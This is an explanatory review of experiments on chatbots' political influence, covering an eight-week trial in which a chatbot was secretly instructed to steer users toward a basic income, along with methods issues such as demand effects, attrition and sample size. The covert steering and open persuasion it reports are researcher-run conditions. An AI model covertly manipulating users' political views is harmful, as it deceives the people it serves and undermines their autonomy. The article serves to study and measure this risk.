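The final survey asked three questions about a basic income, which the researchers combined into an index. About 81 percent of each group answered. The table compares the steered group with everyone who had used the unmodified chatbot. It also compares the open conversation with the placebo chat. Positive numbers mean movement towards the side the chatbot argued for.

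| Outcome | Eight weeks of secret steering | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude index | 0.034 SD (95% interval −0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 SD (0.305 to 0.412) |
| Same effect on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Yes-or-no vote on $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

The steering effect is only just statistically significant. The researchers had predicted its direction, so they tested only for movement towards the chatbot's side and got a p-value of 0.025. A test for movement in either direction would have given about 0.05, the usual cut-off. The seven weekly surveys before the final one asked only one of the three questions, and the effect was not distinguishable from zero in any of them.

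The yes-or-no figures come from an analysis the researchers did not plan. They treated a neutral answer as a vote against the payment, so someone who moved from neutral to slight support counted as a new yes vote. A different rule could have produced different percentages, but would probably not have closed a 20-point gap.

### Why rarity explains only part of the gap

The small effect is only partly explained by how few people met the intended argument. Steering raised the share who met it by 51 percentage points, so the effect among those reached was 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.07 SD (95 percent interval 0.000 to 0.136). If limited exposure were the whole explanation, those people should have moved about as much as people who had the open conversation, which was 0.36 SD. Limited exposure therefore accounts for a factor of about two in the tenfold gap between 0.36 and 0.034 SD, which leaves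 a factor of about five to explain.

The chatbot could persuade people. In a separate test on 1,000 people, a single conversation about a basic income moved attitudes by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude. In the earlier pilot, the same platform also shifted views of social media when the researchers paid people to discuss it.

A more likely reason is that a passing remark persuades less than a conversation on the subject. In a typical steered conversation, the sentences naming the policy totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in a typical open one. A user who has asked for help with a household budget may also skim a remark about government policy.

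Fading probably contributed to the difference too. The open conversation took place minutes before the questions, while many people in the steered group had seen their last mention days or weeks earlier. Among people who had a conversation suited to the subject within 24 hours of the final survey, the overall effect was 0.099 SD. The estimated effect among those reached was 0.14 SD, still only two-fifths of the effect of the open conversation. The researchers warn against reading this comparison as causal, because people's own choice of topics determined who was in the group.

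Velez and colleagues also report that more exposure did not lead to more persuasion. They used people's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many openings for persuasion the chatbot would find. In the steered group, the third of people with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the third with the fewest averaged 0.78, but the effect was no larger in the third with the most.

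This is weak evidence that repetition does not matter. If each persuasive conversation contributed equally to the 0.034 SD, and people had 1.2 of them on average, one more would add about 0.03 SD. The top and bottom thirds would then differ by about 0.03 SD, which is too small for the experiment to detect reliably.

### What the users noticed

Even this restrained steering slightly affected how people saw the chatbot. People who used the steered version rated it 0.13 SD higher on trying to persuade them and 0.12 SD higher on feeling biased than people who used the unmodified version. They were also 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it or to keep using it. On a five-point scale, each difference is a little over a tenth of a point.

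The steering did not clearly change users' behaviour. Those exposed to it sent about as many messages as the others and reported similar trust in the platform. The steering might eventually have driven some of them away, but eight weeks of paid use could not show that, because leaving would have cost them money.

People noticed attempts to persuade them far more easily in the open conversation. They rated it 1.55 SD higher than the placebo chat on trying to persuade them and 1.28 SD higher on bias. A company that wanted larger effects would have to argue more openly, and the researchers conclude that regulators and customers could then catch the company more easily.

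That reasoning applies less well to unintended influence. A company whose chatbot leans one way by accident has no secret plan, but it may not know there is anything to fix. Users may not notice either if the chatbot has leaned that way for as long as they have used it.

### What the experiment implies for unsteered chatbots

The comparison group also used a chatbot, so the 0.034 SD is the effect of adding deliberate steering to an ordinary chatbot. The experiment did not estimate the effect of the ordinary chatbot itself. DeepSeek and Claude may both lean one way on economic policy without any hidden instruction, but every group talked to the same two models, so any effect of that lean would cancel out when the researchers compared the groups.

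The steering also differs from a slant in direction. The chatbot argued against each user's own view, which raised support for a basic income by 0.057 SD among opponents and lowered it by 0.022 SD among supporters. Because the steered group had 855 supporters and 468 opponents, the two shifts nearly cancel out, and average support rises by only about 0.006 SD. A slanted chatbot would push supporters and opponents the same way, so individual shifts of the same size would add up.

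The hidden instruction covered a single policy, but a slant can also run through many subjects. A model that favours government spending, for example, might do so in answers about housing, health and schools. Users would still see those answers only if they asked about those subjects. On the researchers' platform, immigration came up in 0.3 percent of conversations and abortion in 0.04 percent. If everyone raised these subjects equally often, someone who had 65 conversations over the eight weeks would have had about an 18 percent chance of discussing immigration at least once, and a 3 percent chance of discussing abortion.

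A voter who asks a chatbot about a policy has chosen the subject and reads the reply because she wants it, and the whole reply is about that policy. In its length and the attention she gives it, a default chatbot's answer to a political question resembles the open conversation more than the secret steering, although it is usually less one-sided. This is the main reason not to treat 0.07 SD as a ceiling on how much a slanted answer can influence the person who reads it.

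The experiment's design probably produced a larger effect than steering would have in normal life. The researchers paid people $4 for each week they held at least ten conversations, and added features partly to create openings for the argument. They also picked an issue on which people hold their opinions loosely, and expect smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election.

Other features probably lowered it. The consent form told participants they might encounter persuasive information, and the experiments with warnings suggest that this can make people more resistant. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a slant from training could affect every answer. Participants had also used this chatbot for only four weeks before the steering began.

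The researchers list six departures from their registered plan. Most matter little for the main result, because the researchers registered that comparison before collecting any outcome data. One departure affects the analysis of predicted openings. The researchers had planned to check the predictions before anyone saw results, but they ran the check about eleven hours after the final survey opened, when they had already looked at preliminary figures. The check used only conversation logs, so the results could hardly have changed its outcome. The cancelled second follow-up is a larger loss, because without it nobody can say whether the 0.034 SD difference lasted.

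### Whether familiarity makes a chatbot more persuasive

If people come to trust a chatbot as they use it, experiments with an unfamiliar one could understate chatbots' influence. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version had access to earlier conversations, another used a questionnaire about the user's life, and a third had no information about the user.

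In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot with each session, rated it as more competent and said they were more likely to take its advice. But they felt no closer to the personalised versions, and after the first session they were less inclined to take advice from those than from the version with no information about them.

The experiment had no political questions, and advice about a partner may work differently from advice about a tax. The rise over the five days is also weaker evidence than the comparison between versions. Everyone used a chatbot every day and the topic changed daily, so there was no comparison group to show how the ratings would have changed without repeated use. The tenth of participants who dropped out may also have included people who disliked the conversations.

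The eight-week experiment was a rough test of whether growing trust leads to political influence. Participants' average trust in the platform rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5 during the four weeks before the steering. The steering then moved people who trusted the platform by 0.060 SD and people who did not by 0.021 SD. This difference is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance.

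Using a chatbot for weeks might also affect voters without changing their opinions. MIT News describes a study that tracked 67 people for four weeks as they judged news headlines. People who used chatbots to verify facts got worse at detecting misinformation on their own once they lost access. Such a voter might be easier for a campaign to mislead, even if the chatbot had never favoured a party. The study had too few participants to give a reliable estimate of the risk, but its result is a reason to run a larger one.

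### The trial that nobody seems to have run

The most direct test of unintended influence would be to give some voters an ordinary chatbot for weeks, keep it from others, and compare the two groups' politics. No published trial appears to have done all of this, but a few have done part of it.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. Of the people in the two-week group who completed the final survey, 81 percent had stayed off AI for the whole period.

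Participants who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the others, by 0.10 SD, and saw more people in person. Some said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would normally get from a chatbot. The researchers did not measure political views, but their result matters for studies that do. If people without a chatbot talk more to friends and family, some of that talk will be about politics. A difference in their votes could then come from those conversations rather than from the lack of chatbot answers.

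An older British experiment did measure political views, but only within a single session. For *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia recruited 1,041 working-age adults with ChatGPT accounts in July 2023. They encouraged about half to use ChatGPT for three work tasks and told the rest not to. The tasks were improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a difficult passage.

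Afterwards, the people who had used ChatGPT placed themselves further to the left and were more supportive of government training programmes, but they were no more worried about their own jobs. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that using the technology made people think about workers who might lose out from it. If so, the influence came from seeing what a chatbot can do, and even a perfectly politically balanced chatbot would have had the same effect.

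The change in political self-description may be shallower than it sounds. Participants answered questions about government support for workers just before placing themselves between left and right. Those who had just backed more training and benefits may have chosen a left-wing label to be consistent, and the researchers' analysis supports this reading. ChatGPT was also new to many participants in 2023, so the same tasks might have less effect on people who use it every day.

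| Trial | What the researchers assigned | Duration | Political outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues | Secret steering or an unmodified chatbot | Eight weeks | Support for a basic income |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks or one day without AI assistants | Two weeks | None |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Personalised or unpersonalised chatbot | Five days | None |
| Haslberger and colleagues | Work tasks with or without ChatGPT | One session | Policy views and left-right position |
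| Luettgau and colleagues | Chatbot or internet search | One session | Political knowledge and views |
| Ash and colleagues | Purpose-built voter guide as a chatbot or a web page | Three surveys around an election | Knowledge, turnout and votes |

### What such a trial would involve

The research proposal *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* outlines a six-month study that would randomly assign 600 to 900 adults to three groups. One group would get free access to a chatbot with its ordinary settings. Another would get the same model with an instruction to present several perspectives and separate facts from values. The third would get no access and carry on with its usual media.

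The researchers would survey participants at the start, after three months and after six months about eight to ten policy areas and their feelings toward the opposing party. To protect privacy, they would log the topics of conversations but not the text. The logs would show who had talked about politics but not whether the chatbot's answers favored one side, so the researchers would also need to test the same model separately or get permission to read some conversations.

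In this design, comparing people who have the ordinary chatbot with people who have none measures everything that access changes, including time spent with friends or reading the news. Comparing the ordinary chatbot with the balanced one comes closer to isolating the effect of slant and sycophancy, because both groups use a chatbot in much the same way.

At the proposed size, the trial would probably miss an effect as small as the 0.034 SD found in the eight-week experiment. If each group has 300 people and their earlier answers explain three-quarters of the variation in their later ones, the trial would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of about 0.11 SD. Detecting 0.034 SD would take roughly 3,400 people in each group, all of whom would have to stay in the trial for six months.

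Another difficulty, noted in the proposal, is keeping the comparison group away from chatbots. Suppose 90 percent of the people who receive a chatbot use one, but so do 60 percent of the people who don't, because they can open ChatGPT on their phones. The trial then changes chatbot use for only 30 percent of people, so an effect of 0.05 SD among users would appear as a difference of 0.015 SD between the groups. Because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of that difference, the trial would need about 11 times as many people as one in which everybody in one group used a chatbot and nobody in the other did.

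Blocking access, as Zhao and colleagues did, would reduce this problem but make the sample less typical. They accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably left out those who depend on it most. Their trial was designed to detect effects of 0.3 SD. Detecting political effects a tenth as large would take about a hundred times as many people, or more than 60,000, and paying each of them $80 for two weeks would cost about $5 million. Better baseline questions could considerably reduce the number of people needed. Researchers would also have to deal with the AI summaries in search results, which are hard to block without blocking the search engine.

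Assigning people to different default chatbots might be more practical, because nobody would have to give up AI. Researchers could give half of a sample a free subscription to a model that leans noticeably left in tests and the other half one to a model that leans less, then survey both groups before and after an election. They could see whether the difference in slant mattered, but they would miss any effect the two chatbots share, and the models would differ in other ways too. If the researchers recruited from voter files, they could also check turnout in official records.

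### Why comparing users with non-users does not settle the matter

Without such a trial, comparing the votes of chatbot users and non-users can show a difference that chatbots did not cause. Suppose a town has 1,000 younger voters, of whom 60 percent use chatbots and 60 percent vote for the left, and 1,000 older voters, of whom 20 percent use chatbots and 40 percent vote for the left. Suppose also that chatbots have no effect, so users and non-users within each age group vote the same way. Across the whole town, 55 percent of users still vote for the left, compared with 47 percent of non-users, because users are more often young.

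Researchers who know everyone's age can correct for it by comparing users and non-users of the same age, but other differences are harder to measure. *Will News Find Them With Generative AI?* uses a representative survey in Germany to examine whether people who use AI for news already follow the news or belong to groups that usually pay it little attention. In either case, users would differ from non-users in political interest before they used a chatbot, and a survey question about interest measures only part of that difference.

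Following the same people over time controls for differences that stay constant, such as where someone grew up, but not for events that change both chatbot use and votes. A voter who loses her job may start using a chatbot to write applications and may also turn against the government. A panel study would record that she began using a chatbot and then switched parties, although the job loss caused both.

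Politics can also affect chatbot use. A voter may ask a chatbot about rival parties because she already doubts her own. Zu found that American users became more opinionated in their conversations after the 2024 result, which shows that political events can change how people use chatbots. When effects are a percentage point or less, even a slight error from any of these sources could exceed them.

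Natural experiments, in which an outside event changes access to chatbots, can avoid some of these problems. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) found that political comments on an online platform became more ideologically polarised after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But the release fell between the midterm elections and a congressional committee's criminal referral of Donald Trump, either of which could have changed what people wrote, so the researchers repeated the analysis with false release dates. If other events or a longer trend were responsible, a similar change would appear at those dates too.

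The paper describes its result as a change in what people expressed on the platform, not in what they believed. This matters because people can use ChatGPT to write their comments. Röttger and colleagues found that AI help made writers seem more extreme to readers, so comments could become more polarised even if no author's opinion changed. The comparison also covers everyone on the platform, including people who had never used ChatGPT.

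An outage that cut off one chatbot in the last days of a campaign would be a cleaner natural experiment, because its timing would be unrelated to voters' politics. But researchers could compare official vote counts only if the outage affected some areas and not others, and many users would switch to another chatbot.

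## Errors that can create or hide an effect

Random assignment avoids comparing people who chose to use chatbots with people who did not. But a randomised experiment can still give the wrong answer if participants guess its purpose, drop out of one group more than another, or let an AI answer for them. These errors matter more in studies of default chatbots than in studies of chatbots instructed to persuade, because default chatbots may have smaller effects. An error of two percentage points makes little difference to an estimated effect of 20 points, but it could create or hide an effect of one point.

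### Answers that please the researchers

A demand effect arises when participants guess what the researchers expect and adjust their answers. Suppose someone discusses rent control with a chatbot for ten minutes and then gets a survey question about it. She can easily guess that the researchers want to know whether she changed her mind. If she wants to help, she may report a change that never happened, which makes the effect look too large. If she resents the attempt to persuade her, she may deny a real change, which makes the effect look too small.

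The wording of a question can add to the problem. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations with chatbots, asked participants for their view of feminism again afterwards. The question began, "Given your conversation/reflection exercise we would like you to again consider", which links the answer to the exercise and suggests that the participant's view might have changed.

A cover story makes a study's purpose harder to guess. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, told 527 Americans that they were helping to collect data for training AI. The participants learned only at the end that the study measured changes in their attitudes. But people who think they are training an AI may write differently from people who want an answer.

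Giving the control group a placebo chat removes any effect of simply talking to a chatbot from the comparison. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) checked whether the placebo itself had an effect. They had some Democrats talk to a chatbot playing a Republican, others debate cats and dogs with a chatbot, and others play the video game Space Invaders. The first group then rated Republicans at 29 on a warmth scale from 0 to 100, compared with 17 in both other groups, so chatting about pets made no visible difference. But a placebo can't remove all demand effects, because only the people who had talked to the "Republican" had reason to expect a question about Republicans.

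Researchers can also wait before asking, ideally in a survey that seems unrelated to the first. When Lira Luttges and colleagues repeated the experiment and surveyed people again a week later, the effect had fallen from 0.46 to 0.05 standard deviations (SD). Politeness that wore off may explain some of the first result, but real warmth could have faded just as fast. Randomly varying the delay would help separate the two. If half the participants answered at once and half answered the next day in a seemingly unrelated survey, most real persuasion should last until the second survey, but the wish to please should be gone by then.

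Researchers can also discourage polite answers by making participants act on them. In another experiment by the same team, participants chose between spending three minutes talking with a real supporter of the other party and three minutes reflecting on their own death, and then had to do what they had chosen. Sixty-seven percent of those who had talked to the chatbot playing an opponent chose the conversation, compared with 61 percent of those who had talked about pets.

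### Measuring demand on purpose

Researchers can also create demand deliberately to measure its effect. Suppose 54 percent of people support a policy after a political chat and 50 percent after a placebo chat. The researchers repeat the experiment, telling a random half of each group that they expect high support and the other half that they expect low support. In the political group, support is then 56 percent in the half told "high" and 52 percent in the half told "low". In the placebo group, the figures are 51 and 49 percent.

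The smallest effect consistent with these answers is 52 − 51, or 1 point, and the largest is 56 − 49, or 7 points. The true effect should lie between them if the deliberate hints were at least as strong as anything participants picked up on their own.

de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, applied this approach to 11 standard tasks from economics experiments. Their bounds averaged 0.13 SD, which they consider modest. A later review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, also concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem. For chatbots, though, 0.13 SD is almost four times the effect of eight weeks of secret steering. Demand biases a comparison only if it differs between the groups, but even a fraction of 0.13 SD would matter for effects this small.

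### Whether the reassuring evidence applies to a conversation

The most direct evidence from political surveys comes from *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018), which repeated five well-known experiments in online surveys with more than 12,000 people. In one, participants read an article about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally, and some versions emphasised free speech. In another, participants chose between news stories from different outlets.

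The researchers told randomly selected participants what they expected to find. In one survey, they told different people to expect opposite results. This did not make participants more likely to confirm the hypothesis. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, offering 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis increased the effect by 14 percentage points in one experiment and by about 5 in another. The same offer had no detectable effect in samples from the survey company Qualtrics.

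These results weaken the common objection that survey participants say what researchers want to hear. But there are several reasons to doubt that the results fully apply when the question comes right after a conversation.

Mummolo and Peterson argue that participants in an ordinary survey experiment struggle to work out its design because they see only one version of the material. When participants got no hint, about a third picked the right hypothesis from a list. A chatbot that argues for rent control for ten minutes makes the researchers' interest much easier to guess. Online surveys also have no researcher whose reactions participants can read, which Mummolo and Peterson describe as the main source of demand effects in laboratories. A chatbot that replies to each message and thanks the participant may bring back some of the social pressure found in a laboratory.

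Inattention may also explain their result, since many participants couldn't identify the hypothesis even after reading it. A 2019 blog post, *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention*, discusses the argument that demand effects are absent because people aren't paying attention. If so, the result would be less reassuring for chatbot studies, where people have to pay some attention to type replies.

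People who had guessed the purpose of their first experiment showed a 6-point larger effect in their second, a difference that could be due to chance. If it were real and entirely due to demand, it would raise an average effect of 18 points to about 21. Mummolo and Peterson conclude that this would rarely change a study's findings unless the study was looking for very small effects. Studies of unintended influence usually look for effects that small, so demand could change their findings.

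In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to the same persuasive chatbot about one of 60 policies. Attitudes moved towards the chatbot's side by 12.6 points out of 100 among participants who received no disclosure, and by 13.1 points among those who saw a label identifying it as AI. The shift was only 6.3 points among those who also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for.

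Telling participants which side the chatbot was on halved the shift, which should not have happened if they mainly wanted to give the expected answer. This is evidence against eagerness to please as the main cause of large persuasion effects. However, the disclosure revealed the goal of the campaign behind the chatbot, not the researchers' hypothesis. Some participants may have guessed that the researchers expected them to resist. If so, part of the drop was itself a demand effect.

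Demand effects should be a smaller problem when the chatbot isn't arguing for a side. Someone who has just read a balanced account of rent control may guess the study's topic but not which way the researchers expect her answer to move.

### People who leave before the end

Attrition is the loss of participants during a study. If the same kinds of people leave both groups at the same rate, the study loses precision but the comparison stays fair. If the groups lose different kinds of people or lose them at different rates, which is called differential attrition, the estimate can be too high or too low. For example, if opponents of a wealth tax find a chatbot's answers irritating and quit the study, average support for the tax will be higher among the remaining chatbot users, even if the chatbot persuaded no one.

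Suppose researchers assign 1,000 people to a political chat and 1,000 to a comparison group, with these results:

| | Comparison group | Chat group |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Finished | 900 (90%) | 800 (80%) |
| Finishers who support the policy | 450 (50%) | 432 (54%) |

Comparing the finishers in each group gives an estimated effect of +4 points. But the comparison group includes 100 extra finishers who would have quit if they had been in the chat group. The researchers don't know which 100 they are, so they calculate the effect in the two extreme cases.

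If all 100 support the policy, removing them leaves 350 supporters among 800 people, or 43.75 percent. The effect is then 54 − 43.75, or +10.25 points. If all 100 oppose it, removing them leaves 450 supporters among 800, or 56.25 percent, and the effect is −2.25 points. The data are therefore consistent with any effect from −2.25 to +10.25 points, even before allowing for chance.

These limits, which economists call Lee bounds, assume that being assigned to the chat could make some people quit but could not make anyone stay who would otherwise have quit, so everyone who finished in the chat group would also have finished in the comparison group. The assumption fails if some people quit because the placebo chat is dull but would have stayed for a political one. The bounds also apply only to people who would finish whichever group they were in. To cover all 2,000 people without assuming anything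 about who left, the researchers would have to allow each missing person to be either a supporter or an opponent, which would give a range from −11.8 to +18.2 points.

Equal response rates make bias from attrition less likely but do not rule it out. A political chat might drive away conservatives while a placebo chat drives away the same number of people who are bored by small talk. Researchers can check for this by comparing the initial characteristics of the people who finished in each group. In the eight-week experiment, where response rates were almost identical, Velez and colleagues tested whether 20 characteristics predicted dropout differently in the three groups and found no sign that they did. If the test had found a difference, they planned to give more weight to participants who resembled those who left. Neither the test nor the weighting can correct for unmeasured characteristics.

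The design of a chat window could also cause people to quit. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (Bermudez Schettino, Dasmeh and Brinkmann, 2026) tested a tool that adds chatbots to surveys. A complete reply typically took 12 to 16 seconds, and the slowest 5 percent took more than half a minute. People assigned to read a web page have no such wait. The developers have not measured whether the wait affects dropout, but they suggest randomly varying how replies appear and comparing how many people abandon the chat.

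Researchers can reduce attrition by paying most of the fee at the end and making the two tasks equally long and interesting. They can also put the tedious parts of a study before random assignment, so that impatient people drop out before joining a group.

### People the researchers remove

Researchers often exclude participants who send no messages, fail an attention check or answer too quickly. If they do this after random assignment, they can create an effect where none exists.

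Suppose researchers ask one group of 1,000 people to chat with a chatbot about politics and a placebo group of the same size to chat with it about autumn. In each group, 200 people have no interest in politics. Thirty percent of them support a policy, compared with 55 percent of everyone else, so overall support is 50 percent in both groups. The chatbot changes nobody's mind. But the 200 uninterested people in the political group type nothing, and the researchers drop them, which raises measured support in that group to 55 percent. Everyone in the placebo group chats, so nobody is dropped and support stays at 50 percent. The researchers then report a 5-point effect that comes entirely from dropping those 200 people.

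The solution is to analyse everyone in their assigned group, including the people who said nothing. Researchers can still use the resulting intention-to-treat effect to calculate the effect among those reached. Aldahoul and colleagues reported their results with and without the silent participants, so readers could see that excluding them barely changed the results.

Memory checks can cause the same problem less obviously. In the disclosure experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 97.8 percent of the people who saw only the AI label remembered it, but 29.5 percent of those who saw no label wrongly said they had seen one. Excluding everyone who answered incorrectly would have removed about 2 percent of the labelled group and 30 percent of the unlabelled group.

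Technical problems can exclude people too. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) randomly assigned people to a human or an AI persuader. Those assigned to a human were less likely to get a partner, because a human had to be available. Analysing only the people who got a partner could have made the human group more patient than the AI group. The study reports that the difference in matching did not change who was in the analysis.

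Screening people before assignment is much safer than screening them after it. Velez and colleagues admitted only recently active users of their platform to the main experiment, which reduced the sample from 4,423 enrolled users to 3,196. The screening made the sample less typical, but it could not make the groups differ, because nobody had been assigned to one yet.

### Who takes part, and whether a person is answering

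Many of the experiments use participants from paid online panels, who take surveys often. Some hurry through and ignore the chatbot's answers, which then can't influence them, so inattention usually makes an effect look smaller. Panel members may also be more used to chatbots than other voters are, but it is hard to say whether this makes the measured effect larger or smaller.

Volunteers for longer studies tend to be politically engaged, as they were in the eight-week experiment. Practical decisions can also shape a sample. Velez and colleagues left out nearly all Yahoo email addresses because they worried the invitations would not arrive.

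Weighting can correct for differences that researchers have measured. Suppose a chatbot moves engaged voters by 1 point and other voters by 3. If engaged voters make up 80 percent of the sample but half of the electorate, the average effect is 1.4 points in the sample and 2 in the electorate. Researchers who know how engaged each person is can calculate the electorate's average from the same data. Weighting can't correct the estimate if the people who volunteer differ from other voters in ways that no voter file or survey records.

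A newer problem is that AI may be writing some participants' answers. Sean Westwood warned in 2025 that AI can write convincing survey answers. In a chatbot experiment, AI could also write the participant's side of the conversation, so the chatbot's arguments would reach another language model instead of a person.

If AI-written answers ignore the treatment, they dilute the effect. With 10 percent of such answers in each group, a true effect of 4 points would appear as 3.6. AI-written answers could also inflate the effect, because an AI that keeps the whole conversation in memory might adopt the chatbot's arguments more readily than a person would, or infer the researchers' hypothesis and answer accordingly. Mummolo and Peterson's reassuring results come from surveys in 2017 and 2018, before such tools were available.

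Attention checks were designed to catch careless people, and an AI may pass them easily. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that AI tools may hide poor participant quality, and recommends recording signs of activity such as idle time and keyboard use. The study of AI and human persuaders disabled copying and pasting for everyone. This stops people from pasting in a chatbot's reply, but they could still retype it or use a program that controls the keyboard.

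Checking participants' identities before the study begins offers more protection. Velez and colleagues emailed each invitation to an address from the voter file and included a single-use code, so one person could not easily pose as hundreds of voters. A real voter could still have asked an AI to fill in the weekly survey.

The guidelines also recommend giving the comparison group the same screen layout with the AI features switched off. Otherwise an attractive chat window could make people more engaged, and researchers might attribute the effect of that engagement to the chatbot's answers.

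### How many people it takes to see one percentage point

A perfectly designed experiment can still miss an effect if it is too small. For two equal groups, the number of people needed is:

**people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance ÷ effect²**

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, and the 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. An evenly split vote has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, so detecting a change of one percentage point, or 0.01, takes about 39,200 people per group.

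Asking people before the experiment how they intend to vote reduces this number, because researchers can then look for changes rather than compare only final answers. If the earlier answers explain 80 percent of the variance in the later ones, only the remaining 20 percent affects the number, which falls to about 7,800.

| Effect on vote share | People per group | If earlier answers explain 80% of the variance |
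|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,600 | 310 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 2,000 |
| 1 point | 39,200 | 7,800 |
| 0.5 points | 156,800 | 31,400 |

These are the numbers of participants who must finish the study. If a fifth drop out, the researchers need to start with 49,000 people per group instead of 39,200.

Earlier answers can realistically explain 80 percent of the variance only when few people change their minds. In an evenly split race, that figure implies that about 5 percent of people would give a different answer the second time even without a chatbot, which is plausible for a presidential election. Chatbots might matter most in contests like school board races, where perhaps 20 percent would change their answer. Earlier answers would then explain only 36 percent of the variance, and the experiment would need more people, about 25,100 per group.

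Asking people the same question twice could bias their second answers. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* describes the worry that the first question alerts people to the topic, encourages them to stay consistent, or leads them to give the answer they think the researchers want. Staying consistent would hide an effect, while trying to please the researchers would usually exaggerate it. The same paper cites a study by Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), which found that asking twice made estimates much more precise and did not bias them. Researchers can limit the risk by asking the first question days earlier, mixed in with many other questions.

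Small experiments also exaggerate the effects they do find. When Velez and colleagues treated support for a monthly payment as a yes-or-no vote, their estimate of the secret steering's effect had a standard error of 1.36 points. Such an experiment would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of about 3.8 points. If the true effect were 1 point, only about one experiment in nine would give a statistically significant result, and almost all of those results would be at least 2.7 points. A reader who saw only the significant results would think the effect was nearly three times its true size.

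A result that is not significant doesn't show that there is no effect. To support that conclusion, researchers can decide in advance what size of effect would be too small to matter, then test whether the data rule out anything larger. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did this for the AI label, setting the limit at 3.7 points. Their estimate was 0.06 points, with a 90 percent confidence interval from −1.97 to 2.08, so they could reject any effect beyond the limit. A study of effects on an election would need a much lower limit, and therefore a much larger experiment.

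### Many outcomes and selective reporting

The more outcomes a study tests, the more likely it is to find an effect that isn't real. If a chatbot has no effect on 20 independent outcomes and researchers test each at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. Political surveys make it easy to run many tests, because researchers can ask about dozens of policies, candidates and groups and then look separately at Democrats, young people and frequent chatbot users.

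Corrections for multiple testing raise the standard of proof as the number of tests increases. The Holm method multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. Velez and colleagues used it for nine questions about how people perceived their chatbot. One question was whether the chatbot seemed to be trying to persuade people. The correction raised its p-value from about 0.005 to 0.049, so a finding that had looked secure was only just significant.

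Corrections for multiple tests don't help if researchers report only the tests that found an effect. Preregistration is meant to prevent this. Before seeing the results, researchers publish their hypotheses, main outcome, sample size, exclusions and method of analysis. Readers can then compare the plan with the paper.

The experiment by Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues shows the benefit of recording predictions in advance. The researchers had predicted that people would become less hostile to the other side if they argued against their own opinion with a chatbot. Instead, arguing for their own opinion reduced hostility more. Because the prediction was on record, the researchers could not claim to have expected this result.

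The same paper also shows why readers should treat unplanned findings differently from planned ones. People who argued against their own view appeared to become 0.17 SD more empathetic in the two weeks after the first session. This was one of many possible comparisons across several outcomes, eight versions of the chatbot task and four points in time, and the non-chatbot comparison group had only ten people. The researchers say the analysis was outside their preregistered plan and served to generate hypotheses. Only people who had passed quality checks after the first session could return for the second, which adds the risk of bias from excluding people after assignment.

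A vague preregistration still lets researchers choose their analysis after seeing the data. If they register "support for a basic income" as the outcome but not how they will treat neutral answers, they can try several rules and report the largest effect. Preregistration also doesn't ensure that null results are published. If 20 teams test a chatbot that has no effect on political views, at least one is likely to find a significant effect by chance, and its paper will seem the most interesting to publish. Journals can reduce this bias by accepting studies based on their design, before anyone knows the results.

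### The distance from everyday use

An experiment can measure its own effect perfectly and still have little bearing on elections. The most obvious reason is that researchers usually assign the topic of conversation. On the platform built by Velez and colleagues, where users could talk about anything, only 0.74 percent of conversations in the eight weeks before October concerned the midterms.

The chatbot in a study may also differ from the ones voters use. Participants in the eight-week experiment could switch to Claude, but only 28 percent did, so the results are mostly about DeepSeek V3.2. Companies also often replace a model before the research on it appears. The three models that moved voters towards Biden in 2024 are now more than two years old. A newer model might be more persuasive, more balanced or both, so nobody can tell whether an old result overstates or understates the effect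 of current models.

Researchers can't rerun a large experiment for each new model, but they can publish the exact version, settings and instructions they used. Others can then put the same questions to a newer model and compare the answers. If the answers have become much more balanced, the old estimate is probably too high for the newer model. This comparison is cheap because it requires no new participants.

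Finally, what people say can differ from what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots asked 14,779 British adults to support real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. People counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website. In the second of two experiments, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points, compared with a chat on a neutral topic. Support for the petitions rose by 0.15 standard deviations.

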